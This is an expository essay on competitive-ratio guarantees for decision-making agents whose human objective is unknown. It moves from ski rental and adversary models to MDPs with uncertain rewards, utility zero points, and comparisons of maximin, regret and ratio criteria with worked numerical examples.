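# Competitive-ratio guarantees for agents acting under uncertain human objectives

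## What is a competitive ratio, and what changes when the unknown is what people want?

A competitive ratio measures how much a decision-maker loses by having to act before it has relevant information. It compares the decision-maker's result with the best result it could have achieved had it known that information from the start, and takes the worst case over everything the information might have been. A guarantee on this ratio does not require an estimate of which cases are likely.

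Computer scientists developed the competitive ratio for online algorithms, which receive their input piece by piece and must commit to a decision at each piece without seeing the rest. These algorithms do not know the future. An agent that acts on behalf of people, whether an AI system or a human assistant, often does not know exactly what those people want either. Designers usually instruct an artificial agent through an objective, or reward function, which scores what the agent does or brings about. Oh (2012) observes in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that writing one down precisely is often very difficult. A competitive ratio for an unknown objective would guarantee that the agent secures at least a stated fraction of what a fully informed agent would have secured, whatever the people turn out to want.

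The field began with the question of how to keep a list in good order. Reaching the item in position i takes i steps, and after each request a program may move the requested item closer to the front. Earlier analysts assumed that requests arrive independently with fixed probabilities. Under that assumption, swapping the requested item with the one just ahead of it does at least as well as moving it all the way to the front. In practice, move-to-front did much better. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, dropped the probabilities. They proved that on any sequence of requests, move-to-front takes at most about twice as many steps as the best possible algorithm, even one that sees the whole sequence in advance. The swapping rule has no such bound. According to Borodin and Pankratov (2019), in the draft textbook *Online Algorithms*, the term "competitive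 ratio" came soon afterwards from a study of memory caches, though Ronald Graham's work on scheduling and Andrew Yao's on bin packing had foreshadowed the method.

### Ski rental

In the standard small example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, but does not know how many days, D, the season will last. Someone who knew D would rent throughout a short season and buy on the first morning of a long one, so they would pay the smaller of D and B, which is the clairvoyant benchmark.

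A simple rule stays close to it: rent for B − 1 days, and buy on day B if there is still snow. When the season ends before day B, the skier has only rented and has paid exactly the clairvoyant cost. Otherwise the skier pays B − 1 in rent plus B for the skis, 2B − 1 in all, against a clairvoyant cost of B. The ratio is at most 2 − 1/B. With skis at 10 that means 19 against 10, a factor of 1.9. (For costs the ratio is a factor of at least 1, and smaller is better. For value it is a fraction between 0 and 1, and larger is better.)

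No deterministic rule improves on this. Such a rule amounts to a fixed buying day i, and the worst season for it is the one that ends on the very day of the purchase. The skier has then paid i − 1 + B. If i is B or less, the clairvoyant cost is i, and the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/i, which shrinks as i grows towards B. If i is B or more, the clairvoyant cost stays at B while the skier's rent keeps rising. The two pressures meet at i = B. With skis at 10:

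| Buying day | Skier pays if the season ends that day | Clairvoyant cost | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

A skier who never buys does worst of all, since the rent grows without limit.

Randomising helps because a season length that is bad for one buying day can be harmless for another. If the skier tosses a fair coin to choose between buying on day 8 and day 10, the worst season costs 18 on average against a clairvoyant cost of 10, a factor of 1.8. The best plan spreads the probability of buying over all of the first B days. In the solution that Borodin and Pankratov give, the skier rents for i days and then buys with probability (c/B)(1 − 1/B)^(B−1−i), for i from 0 to B − 1, where c = 1/(1 − (1 − 1/B)^B). With skis at 10, the skier buys on the first day with probability about 0.06 and on the tenth with probability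 about 0.15, because an early purchase can turn out worse relative to the clairvoyant cost. These probabilities make the expected cost exactly c times the clairvoyant cost for every possible season length. At B = 10 the factor c is about 1.54, and as B grows it approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, proved that this is the best any randomised rule can do. They worked with computer caches, where the same choice arises between a continuing overhead and a single large one, but their argument also applies to skis. Postponing a purchase beyond day B only adds rent in a long season, so we need only consider rival plans that, like the optimal plan, are certain to have bought by day B. Let k be the first day by which the rival is at least as likely to have bought as the optimal plan. On every earlier day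 the rival was less likely to have bought, so it paid more rent on average. If the season ends on day k, the rival has therefore paid at least as much on average as the optimal plan. The optimal plan's factor is c for every season length, so the rival's factor for this season is at least c.

A bound with a matching proof of this kind is tight, meaning that no method can do better under the same assumptions. The best achievable factor depends heavily on those assumptions. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) let the skier receive a single signal, with no content, at a uniformly random moment of the season. That alone lowers the best factors to about 1.478 for deterministic methods and 1.438 for randomised ones, and both are tight.

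A tight ratio also does not always separate good methods from bad ones. Borodin and Pankratov give the example of paging, where a computer with room for k pages in fast memory must choose which page to evict. Evicting the least recently used page and evicting the oldest page both have a ratio of k, so both look worse as memory grows. In practice, more memory helps, and the first method is much better. The ratio does not reflect this because the clairvoyant benchmark also improves with more memory, and because the worst case does not account for real programs' tendency to return to the same data.

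### What the adversary may know

Proofs about competitive ratios usually use an adversary who knows the agent's rule and picks the input that gives the worst ratio. The adversary can predict every move of a deterministic rule, but if the agent makes random choices, the result depends on whether the adversary sees their outcomes.

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix the whole input before the algorithm makes any random choices. An adaptive adversary sees each of the algorithm's decisions before choosing the next piece of input. There are two kinds of adaptive adversary, because the algorithm can be compared with either the adversary's performance when it also has to decide as it goes along, or its best possible performance in hindsight.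 The paper proves that if a randomised algorithm guarantees some factor against an adaptive adversary with hindsight, then some deterministic algorithm guarantees the same factor, so randomising gives no advantage in that case.

In ski rental, the adaptive adversary ends the season on the day the skier buys. Karlin and colleagues showed for a continuous version of the problem that no strategy can then guarantee a ratio below 2. The ratio of 1.58 holds only against an oblivious adversary, which is a reasonable assumption for skiing because buying skis doesn't affect how long the snow lasts.

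The 1.58 is also an average over the coin flips, and a single skier gets only one set of flips. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) quantifies the difference. If the season ends halfway to the break-even point, there is a probability of about 0.38 that the randomised skier has already bought and so pays at least twice the clairvoyant cost. The deterministic skier would pay exactly the clairvoyant cost.

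### When the hidden number is a fact about a person

The arithmetic is the same whether D depends on the weather or on what the skier wants. In MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006), a set of class notes, the skier does not know when they "might get sick of skiing", and in University of Washington's *On-line Algorithms* the decision to carry on after each lesson depends partly on how much the skier enjoyed it. The same problem arises when an assistant program pays for a service on someone's behalf, such as language lessons at 1 a month or a lifetime licence at B. The person will want lessons for D months and then stop caring. The hidden input is a fact about what the person wants, and each value of D stands for a different possible objective. The proofs carry over line by line. An assistant that pays monthly for B − 1 months and then buys the licence never spends more than 2 − 1/B times what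 it would have spent had it known D in advance.

The randomised guarantee is harder to carry over because people, unlike snow, can respond to what an agent does for them. If buying a lifetime licence itself tends to end the person's enthusiasm, the person behaves like an adaptive adversary, even without malice. The 1.58 guarantee then no longer holds, but the deterministic bound still does.

The lessons are still an easy case because they have two features that objectives in general do not. First, the person reveals the hidden fact gradually, by asking or not asking for another month, and the assistant can see its own costs on the bill. Second, the list of possibilities is complete, because D has to be a whole number.

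### Unknown reward functions

The general case needs a model of action in which the objective is a separate part, and the usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each such step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy determines how the agent chooses an action in each situation, possibly at random, and its value is the expected total reward. In problems without a fixed end, later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step.

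Suppose an agent plans a day out for somebody it does not know. It starts at home and has two actions, driving to the coast or driving to the mountains. The mountain road is always open. The coast road is open with probability 0.8, and if it is closed, the person spends the day at home. The agent knows all this, but not whether the person is a sea-lover or a walker. A policy is defined by the probability x that the agent sets out for the coast.

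| Where the person spends the day | Probability under the policy | Worth to the sea-lover | Worth to the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.8x | 10 | 0 |
| Home | 0.2x | 0 | 0 |
| Mountains | 1 − x | 4 | 5 |

The second column is a small example of the policy's occupancy measure, which is the probability that the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Only the place matters here because the agent has nothing left to decide on arrival. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the roads but not on anyone's tastes. A policy's value for a given person is the sum of each place's probability times its worth to that person. This gives 8x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 4x, for the sea-lover and 5(1 − x) for the walker. Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this linearity to treat an unknown reward as a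 special case of a wider class of worst-case problems. The last two columns are the candidate set, meaning the objectives that the agent treats as possible.

The competitive ratio for an unknown objective follows directly. Write R for the candidate set, V(π, r) for the value of policy π under objective r, and OPT(r) for the highest value any policy attains under r. The best guarantee available is

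ratio = max over policies π of [ min over objectives r in R of V(π, r) / OPT(r) ]

For the sea-lover the best policy always tries the coast and is worth 8. For the walker it always takes the mountains and is worth 5. The two fractions are (1 + x)/2 and 1 − x. Always trying the coast guarantees nothing, since the walker gets 0. Always taking the mountains guarantees one half. With x = 1/3 both fractions equal two-thirds, and any change to x lowers one of them, so two-thirds is the tight ratio for this problem. (Two other common criteria, maximin and minimax regret, would choose x = 1/9 and x = 4/9.)

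As in ski rental, randomising helps only if the adversary does not see the result of the coin toss. If someone is driven to the mountains and then decides they had really wanted the sea, the guarantee falls back to one half. Even a guarantee of two-thirds on average leaves the walker with a one-in-three chance of a wasted day. Grand-Clément also objects that randomised policies leave part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain in a field such as healthcare.

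Researchers have started to compute guarantees of this form. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) considers a family of welfare functions that ranges from adding up everyone's benefit to counting only the worst-off person. It constructs small sets of policies such that, for every welfare function in the family, some policy in the set comes within a known factor of the best one. This guarantee is weaker than the formula's, because somebody still has to settle on a welfare function before choosing from the set, whereas a single policy committed to in advance has to do well for all of them.

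### Scores nobody shows the agent, and people nobody thought of

The formula looks like the classical one with objectives in place of seasons. But the skier learns D on the last day and can then calculate how well the rule did. The agent that drove to the mountains doesn't observe the 4 or the 5, and it won't learn them from more outings unless somebody tells it.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents in this position in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their model the reward always exists, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes it. For example, when a human supervisor leaves, the task stays the same but the agent stops receiving scores. The agent can then, at best, narrow the reward function down to the set of functions that would have produced the same observations. If even one reward stays hidden permanently,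 no method is guaranteed to find the optimal policy. Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the lowest possible reward wherever it can never observe the true one. In their illustration, the agent settles for gold bars and ignores a path that may lead to a snake or to a more valuable treasure chest, even if the chest is there.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem unsolvable when no single policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot rule out. The day out is unsolvable, but an agent that learns nothing can still guarantee a ratio of two-thirds. A ratio is useful here mainly because it can provide a guarantee even when optimality cannot be guaranteed. However, that guarantee depends entirely on the set of candidate reward functions, which experience will never correct.

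In ski rental, listing the candidates for the unknown takes no judgement. With reward functions, somebody has to choose the candidates, and the true objective may not be among them. Suppose the person who gets into the car suffers from altitude sickness and values a day at the coast at 10 and a day in the mountains at −10. The policy with x = 1/3 is worth −4 to this person, while always trying the coast would have been worth 8, so the ratio is −1/2. The proof of the two-thirds ratio is still correct, but it covers only sea-lovers and walkers.

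Adding the third person to the candidate set corrects the omission but lowers the guarantee from 0.67 to 0.31. Under the best policy, the agent now sets out for the coast about 69 per cent of the time. Adding objectives to the candidate set can never raise the ratio, because the ratio is a minimum over all of them.

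## When is a ratio of human value well defined?

However, adding a constant to every value can raise the ratio without changing anyone's preferences. In the day-out example, a day at home was worth 0 to both people, and the best guarantee was two-thirds. Adding 10 to every entry in the table makes home worth 10 and raises the best guarantee to 0.87, but the sea-lover and the walker still rank all plans, and gambles between plans, as they did before.

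### What preferences settle

The standard theory derives utilities from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have utility 4, and these numbers represent the person's preferences equally well. In general, if a function u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

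Bangkok is worth 75 per cent of Cardiff on the first scale and 80 per cent on the second, so neither percentage is a fact about the traveller. But on both scales Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Preferences determine ratios of differences in value, but not ratios of the values themselves. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that ratios of values would be meaningful if one could argue that some privileged option has a utility of zero.

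The multiplier a matters when there is more than one candidate objective. Two people can make identical choices among the three cities and all lotteries over them, even if the cities range from terrible to wonderful for one person and only from quite bad to bad for the other. An agent that weighs a loss under one objective against a loss under another needs an exchange rate between the two, and these choices do not determine one.

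### A safe action and a bold one

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action and a bold one and may not randomise. Objective 1 assigns the safe action a value of 5 and the bold action 10, while Objective 2 assigns them 5 and 2. The table compares the actions by worst-case ratio, largest regret and lowest value, with the safe action's figure first in each cell. The second and third rows change the numbers without changing the preferences either objective represents.

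| Numbers | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Worst ratio | Largest regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5, 10 | 5, 2 | 0.5, 0.4: safe | 5, 3: bold | 5, 2: safe |
| Add 10 to everything | 15, 20 | 15, 12 | 0.75, 0.8: bold | 5, 3: bold | 15, 12: safe |
| Multiply objective 2 by 10 | 5, 10 | 50, 20 | 0.5, 0.4: safe | 5, 30: safe | 5, 10: bold |

Adding a positive constant to an objective raises an action's value and the benchmark by the same amount, so the regret (the difference between them) stays the same but the ratio moves towards 1. Multiplying an objective by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but makes every regret under that objective ten times as large.

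Maximin's choice stays the same under the first change only because that change adds the same constant to both objectives. The theory equally allows adding 10 to objective 2 alone, which makes the lowest values 5 and 10, so maximin switches to the bold action. The ratio therefore requires only a zero for each objective, and regret requires only an exchange rate between objectives. Maximin requires a way to compare a level of value under one objective with a level under another.

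*Procurement without Priors* (2025), a study of purchasing rules for buyers who have no probabilities to work with, links the three criteria through a single parameter λ. Its rule scores each action by the lowest value of V − λ·OPT across the objectives and chooses the action with the highest score. Setting λ to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives minimax regret. The competitive-ratio criterion uses the λ at which the highest score is zero, and that λ equals the competitive ratio.

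With the original numbers, the safe action scores 5 − 10λ and the bold one 2 − 5λ, so the bold action scores higher once λ exceeds 0.6. The ratio's λ is 0.5, so the safe action has the better ratio. Adding 10 to everything leaves the crossing at 0.6 but raises the ratio's λ to 0.8, so the bold action now has the better ratio. The larger the constant, the closer λ comes to 1 and the more the ratio behaves like minimax regret. If the agent may randomise, its choice changes gradually, and the best policy for the ratio takes the bold action with probability 0.45 before the addition and 0.56 after it.

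### Where to put the zero

One convention sets zero at the status quo, the person's situation before the agent acts. This suits an agent whose job is to make improvements, but it gives a person in pain and a person in comfort the same starting value of zero. It also gives a negative value to any policy that leaves the person worse off.

Setting zero at the value of doing nothing gives a different baseline, because the world changes even when the agent does not act. An untreated illness may get worse, so an agent that keeps the patient stable gets credit. This convention assumes that inaction is well defined, which is doubtful for an agent already steering a car. It also fails when doing nothing is the best action, because the best achievable value is then 0 and the ratio divides by it. If the safe action in the example is to do nothing, the bold action is worth 5 under objective 1 and −3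 under objective 2, so the ratio is undefined under objective 2.

Computer scientists arrived at a third convention, which uses the worst available option as a reference point, while working on a different problem. They use ratios to measure how close a fast algorithm comes to the best solution of a hard problem. *z-Approximations* (2001) points out that if the worst solution's objective value is at most α times the best solution's, an algorithm with a guaranteed factor of α may return the worst solution. Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, report a proof that no score computed only from a solution's value and the optimal value can both rank better solutions higher and stay the same when the objective u is replaced by a·u + b.

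The reason is simple. Take any two results that fall short of their optimum. Some choice of a and b turns the first value and its optimum into the second value and its optimum. A score that ignores a and b must therefore treat all such results alike, however far short they fall. Avoiding this takes a third number, and Ausiello and Paschos use the value of the worst solution:

score = (V − WORST) / (OPT − WORST)

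Under objective 1 the safe action is the worst available, so it scores 0 and the bold action scores 1. Under objective 2 the scores are reversed. Each action on its own guarantees 0, and a fair coin flip between them guarantees 1/2. Adding constants to the objectives or rescaling them doesn't change these scores or guarantees. The three criteria also now agree, because the optimum is 1 under every objective, so the ratio equals the value and the regret is 1 minus the value. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes more generally that maximin and minimax regret coincide when the best achievable welfare is the same in every case.

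But the guarantee now depends on how bad the worst option is. If the agent has a third action worth 0 under both objectives, the scores return to the original ratios, 0.5 for safe and 0.4 for bold, and the safe action ranks first. If the third action is worth −10 instead, the scores are 0.75 and 0.8, and the bold action ranks first. If it is worth −1,000, both actions guarantee more than 0.99, so an agent able to cause a catastrophe would score close to 1 for any action that avoids it.

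Scaling every objective from 0 for its worst conceivable outcome to 1 for its best removes the dependence on what the agent can do, but it assumes that every objective has the same amount at stake. An objective whose outcomes range from terrible to wonderful then counts no more than one whose outcomes are all bad and differ only slightly. Utilities between 0 and 1 are also a common assumption in bounds on distortion, the worst-case loss from a method that uses only comparisons between options.

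None of these zeros follows from people's preferences. Doing nothing is the most natural zero for an assistant that people can leave switched off, provided some available action is better than doing nothing under every candidate objective. The percentage in a guarantee is meaningless without a zero, so whoever states the guarantee has to defend the choice of zero as a judgement about what matters.

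### Negative values, harms and benefits

A negative value can break the ratio in more than one way. If the optimum is positive and the policy's value is negative, the result is a negative fraction, like the −1/2 of the traveller with altitude sickness. If the optimum is itself negative, the ranking reverses: when the best achievable value is −1, a policy worth −2 scores 2 and a policy worth −10 scores 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, accordingly define the competitive ratio only for strictly positive utilities. When every value is negative, one can treat the values as costs and use a factor of at least 1, but this doesn't help with an objective that contains both good and bad outcomes. (The sign of hidden rewards also matters for quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.)

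Even without negative numbers, the ratio depends on whether it counts benefits or harms. Suppose the benchmark succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the agent 98 per cent. The ratio of agent to benchmark is about 0.99 for successes and 2 for failures. These differ because zero means constant failure in the first case and perfect performance in the second.

A guarantee of at least 99 per cent of the benchmark's success rate limits failures least when the benchmark is very good. If the benchmark succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, an agent can fail about 101 times as often and still meet the guarantee. A guarantee of at most twice the benchmark's failure rate is weakest when the benchmark is poor, and any agent meets it once the benchmark fails half the time.

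The same asymmetry can decide whether any useful guarantee exists. Ausiello and Paschos give the example of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. No two of the points left over are linked, and choosing the fewest points leaves the largest such set. A fast algorithm can always find a choice at most twice the minimum size. But in a network of 100 points where the minimum is 50, a choice of 98 meets that guarantee and leaves only 2 points out of a possible 50. For the points left over, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

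In medicine, the choice between comparing death rates and comparing survival rates can change which group appears to need help most. Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, compared the share of COVID-19 patients who died in Mexico and Italy in the first half of 2020. Among patients in their forties, 7.5 per cent died in Mexico and 0.9 per cent in Italy. Among patients in their sixties, the rates were 25.3 and 10.6 per cent. The ratio of death rates, Mexico to Italy, is 8.33 for the younger group and 2.39 for the older, which suggests that being in Mexico disadvantaged the younger patients more. The ratio of survival rates, Italy to Mexico, is 1.07 for the younger group and 1.20 for the older, which suggests the reverse. The difference in risk, 6.6 percentage points for the younger group and 14.7 for the older, is the same size for either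 outcome. Shannin and Brumback ignored other differences between the countries, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

Tests of whether a model treats groups equally have the same problem. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* gives an example in which a medical model detects a condition in 75 per cent of affected patients in one group and 90 per cent in another. The ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which passes the test, but the ratio of miss rates is 2.5, which fails it by a wide margin.

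In 1958, Mindel Sheps proposed using the ratio of death rates when a treatment lowers risk and the ratio of survival rates when it raises risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal argument for this rule. Suppose penicillin triggers a severe allergic reaction in a fixed share of patients, whatever their other risks, and never prevents one. Then the proportion of patients who escape a reaction falls by the same factor in every group, so the ratio of those proportions with and without treatment carries over from one group to another, while the ratio of reaction rates does not. This argument depends on knowing how the treatment works. There may be no comparable knowledge for an agent with an unknown objective, so reporting both ratios and the underlying rates is safer than choosing the more flattering ratio.

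### The case for each criterion

Maximin suits someone who cares about how bad things can get and not about missed opportunities. An agent can also learn to achieve it from little information. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among n actions and sees only its own payoffs, while conditions change arbitrarily. If it tries every action once and then always takes the one whose worst payoff so far is highest, it falls below its maximin level at most n − 1 times, because each payoff below that level permanently rules out an action and at least one action never produces such a payoff. No strategy can ensure near-constant success for the competitive ratio under these conditions, because the agent also needs to know what payoffs it could have received.

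The usual objection to maximin is that it is too pessimistic. Manski quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. Manski confirms that this happens with data from medical trials. When the objective is unknown, the pessimism may result only from the numbers assigned to each objective. In the third row of the table, every value under objective 2 exceeds every value under objective 1, so maximin ignores objective 2. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that John Milnor's axioms for maximin rule out other criteria only if the ranges of payoffs overlap. If some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, the axioms also permit ignoring those states.

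Regret, which goes back to the same work by Savage, excludes costs that no decision affects, so it emphasises cases where the decision matters. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a disaster in which every plan does badly. Minimising the worst cost means choosing whichever plan is slightly better in the disaster, even if it costs much more in every other scenario. In a simulation with three plans and two equally likely scenarios, with all costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for minimax cost.

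In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply regret to unknown reward functions. They prefer it to maximin because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under the same function. If a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate reward function. However, δ has to represent the same amount of value under every candidate. Money provides a common unit in Anderson and Zachary's planning problems, but an agent that doesn't know what people want may have no such unit.

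The ratio's main advantage is that it needs no common unit. *Procurement without Priors* recommends it for being scale-free, but only for the purchasing problem it studies. There is also some evidence that the ratio is a good compromise between criteria. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) considers a seller who doesn't know what buyers are willing to pay, and scores pricing rules against the best possible result on each criterion. If the seller knows only the mean and variance of buyers' valuations, the rule that is best for the ratio scores 0.78 on guaranteed revenue and 0.71 on regret. The rule that is best for regret scores only 0.49 on revenue and 0.58 on the ratio. If the seller knows only the median, the regret rule scores 0 on both revenue and the ratio, although it gives the best guarantee of the three rules in some individual cases. But revenue has an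 obvious zero, so these results do not show that the ratio works as well where the zero is in dispute.

Minimax regret and the ratio have a weakness that maximin does not, which is that adding an option the agent will not take can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent in the original example gets a third action worth 0 under objective 1 and 12 under objective 2. The largest regrets become 7 for safe, 10 for bold and 10 for the third action, so an agent using minimax regret switches from bold to safe. If the third action is instead worth 20 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2, the ratios become 0.25 for safe, 0.4 for bold and 0 for the third action, so an agent maximizing the ratio switches from safe to bold.

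In 1954, Herman Chernoff, another statistician, called this a very serious objection to minimax regret. Manski replies that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that the switch need not lead to an option that is worse than some alternative in every case. This defence is fair when the menu is fixed, but weaker when somebody can add to it. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitably designed dummy option can make any plan win, provided that plan is the single best in at least one scenario. An agent's menu also grows with its abilities, so gaining a skill it never uses could change how it uses its existing ones.

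Anderson and Zachary also show that any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, and is unaffected by irrelevant options, amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. The same holds for the ratio, because taking logarithms turns it into a difference. To remove the problem, the designer would therefore have to say how likely each objective is, or at least act as if they had, which a worst-case guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

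## What ratio can an agent guarantee if it learns nothing about the objective?

An agent that has no probabilities for the candidate objectives and no chance to learn can still guarantee a positive ratio, as long as none of those objectives gives anything a negative value. The size of the ratio depends on how many incompatible things the person might want.

### One part in n

Suppose an agent has n actions and n candidate objectives, and each objective gives a value of 1 to a different action and 0 to all the others. An agent that always takes the same action gets 0 under every objective but one, so it guarantees nothing. An agent that picks an action uniformly at random gets 1/n on average, whichever objective is true. No policy guarantees more, because n probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/n, and the true objective may be the one that rewards the least likely action.

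The same obstacle arises when the n objectives belong to n real people. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) consider two people and two possible outcomes, one benefiting only the first person and the other only the second. Any fixed choice leaves one of them with nothing. They define a person's proportional share as 1/n of the most that person could get from any outcome.

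With randomisation, an agent can guarantee this share for any n non-negative objectives in any environment. It works out the best policy for each objective, draws one of these n policies at random before it starts, and follows it to the end. Write π₁ to πₙ for the policies and suppose that the true objective is rᵢ. The agent's average value is then

(1/n) · [V(π₁, rᵢ) + … + V(πₙ, rᵢ)] ≥ (1/n) · V(πᵢ, rᵢ) = OPT(rᵢ)/n

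The inequality drops every term except the one for πᵢ, which is safe because none of them is negative. (If some were, the harm done by the other n − 1 policies could outweigh the benefit of the right one.)

Social choice theorists call this method random dictatorship, since each person dictates the outcome with probability 1/n. When several outcomes tie as the dictator's favorite, a rule described in *Fair mixing* (2017) picks the one that the most other people also like. Similarly, when the objective an agent has drawn has several best policies, the agent can follow the one that is worth most under the other candidate objectives. This never weakens the guarantee and may strengthen it.

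An agent can always guarantee at least 1/n, and often more. In the day-out example, random dictatorship sets out for the coast half the time and guarantees a ratio of one half, while the best policy sets out for the coast a third of the time and guarantees two-thirds. Grand-Clément shows that for any finite list of reward functions, finding the policy with the best worst-case value is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Dividing each reward function by its optimum first makes the same program find the best ratio.

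Linear programming theory also gives a way to check the answer. Suppose the person is a sea-lover with probability 2/3 and a walker with probability 1/3. The average fraction of the optimum is then (2/3)(1 + x)/2 + (1/3)(1 − x), which equals two-thirds for every x. No policy averages more than two-thirds with these probabilities, so no policy can guarantee more. For every finite list of candidates, some set of probabilities proves the best ratio in this way.

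Random dictatorship's guarantees depend on how the designer writes the list of candidate objectives. If three candidates out of ten share a best policy, the agent follows that policy 30 per cent of the time, which guarantees a ratio of at least 3/10 for each of the three but only 1/10 for each of the others. Giving larger groups more may be fair among real people. Fain and colleagues propose a criterion called the core, under which half the population, if its members have identical preferences, should get at least half of the most it could get. But only one candidate objective is true, and the size of a group of similar candidates may depend only on how finely the designer described them.

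Counting policies avoids this problem. If a set of k policies includes a best one for every candidate, drawing one of them at random guarantees a ratio of 1/k, however long the list of candidates is. If the best policy in the set for each candidate achieves only a fraction f of that candidate's optimum, the guarantee is f/k. An agent could therefore choose a policy by drawing at random from one of the small sets that Kim and colleagues construct, without anyone first settling on a welfare function.

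Random dictatorship, like the ratio itself, needs no common unit of value. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) also avoids a common unit when combining several people's reward functions in one MDP. It bases each person's ranking on the volumes of sets of occupancy measures, so it can apply voting methods such as approval voting and the Borda count.

### Rewards that only the clairvoyant sees

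If the candidate set contains every non-negative reward function, it is infinite, so a guarantee of 1/n is worthless. The ratio then has to depend on the environment instead of the number of candidates. Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024) found the exact ratio in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* while studying a different question, the value of seeing rewards in advance.

In their model, an agent acts for H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. It knows how its actions affect the state and the average reward for each action in each state at each step. It is compared with a clairvoyant agent that also sees the actual rewards before the first step. The first agent is like a taxi driver who knows where passengers usually wait, while the clairvoyant agent is like a driver who also knows where they are waiting today.

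For given averages, the clairvoyant rival's advantage is greatest when rewards are long shots. A long-shot reward with average r is worth r/ε with a tiny probability ε and otherwise nothing. Suppose the agent can open one of two doors, each worth 1 on average. If both are always worth 1, the clairvoyant gains nothing by looking. If each is instead worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, an agent that can't look still gets 1 on average, while the clairvoyant gets 1.99. The clairvoyant falls just short of 2 because both doors occasionally hold a reward and it can open only one. As ε shrinks, it becomes very unlikely that more than one reward appears in an episode, so the clairvoyant almost never has to give up one reward for another, and it collects each almost as often as a policy devoted to that reward alone would.

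Merlis and colleagues then look for the averages that make the comparison worst. Write d(h, s, a) for the occupancy measure of a policy π at step h, and d*(h, s) for the highest probability with which any policy could be in state s at that step. The ratio is

ratio = max over policies π of [ min over h, s, a of d(h, s, a) / d*(h, s) ]

To score well, a policy must give every action in every reachable state a reasonable fraction of the highest chance any policy could give it.

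The only results to consider for the day out are the coast, home and the mountains. A policy that sets out for the coast with probability x gets there with probability 0.8x, which is a fraction x of the 0.8 that the best policy can achieve. The day ends at home only if the policy chooses the coast and the road is closed. This has probability 0.2x out of a possible 0.2, so the fraction is again x. For the mountains, the fraction is 1 − x. The smallest of these fractions is largest at x = 1/2, so the ratio is one half. Knowing that the person is either a sea-lover or a walker raises the ratio to two-thirds.

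### From hidden rewards to a hidden objective

Both agents in this model know the probability distribution of the rewards. Merlis and colleagues contrast this with adversarial problems, where the reward can be anything and only the clairvoyant knows it, and they point out that any upper limit on their ratio also applies there. They do not claim that the formula gives the exact ratio for a fixed, unknown objective, but for non-negative objectives it does, and the derivation takes two lines. Let c be the smallest of the fractions d/d* for a policy π. For every non-negative reward function r,

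OPT(r) ≤ Σ d*(h, s) · r(h, s, a) ≤ (1/c) · Σ d(h, s, a) · r(h, s, a) = V(π, r)/c

If r pays 1 for the action with the smallest fraction and 0 for everything else, then V(π, r)/OPT(r) = c.

The first line proves that π secures at least c under every non-negative objective, and the second proves that it cannot guarantee more. The worst case is therefore a person who cares about only one action, in one state, at one step.

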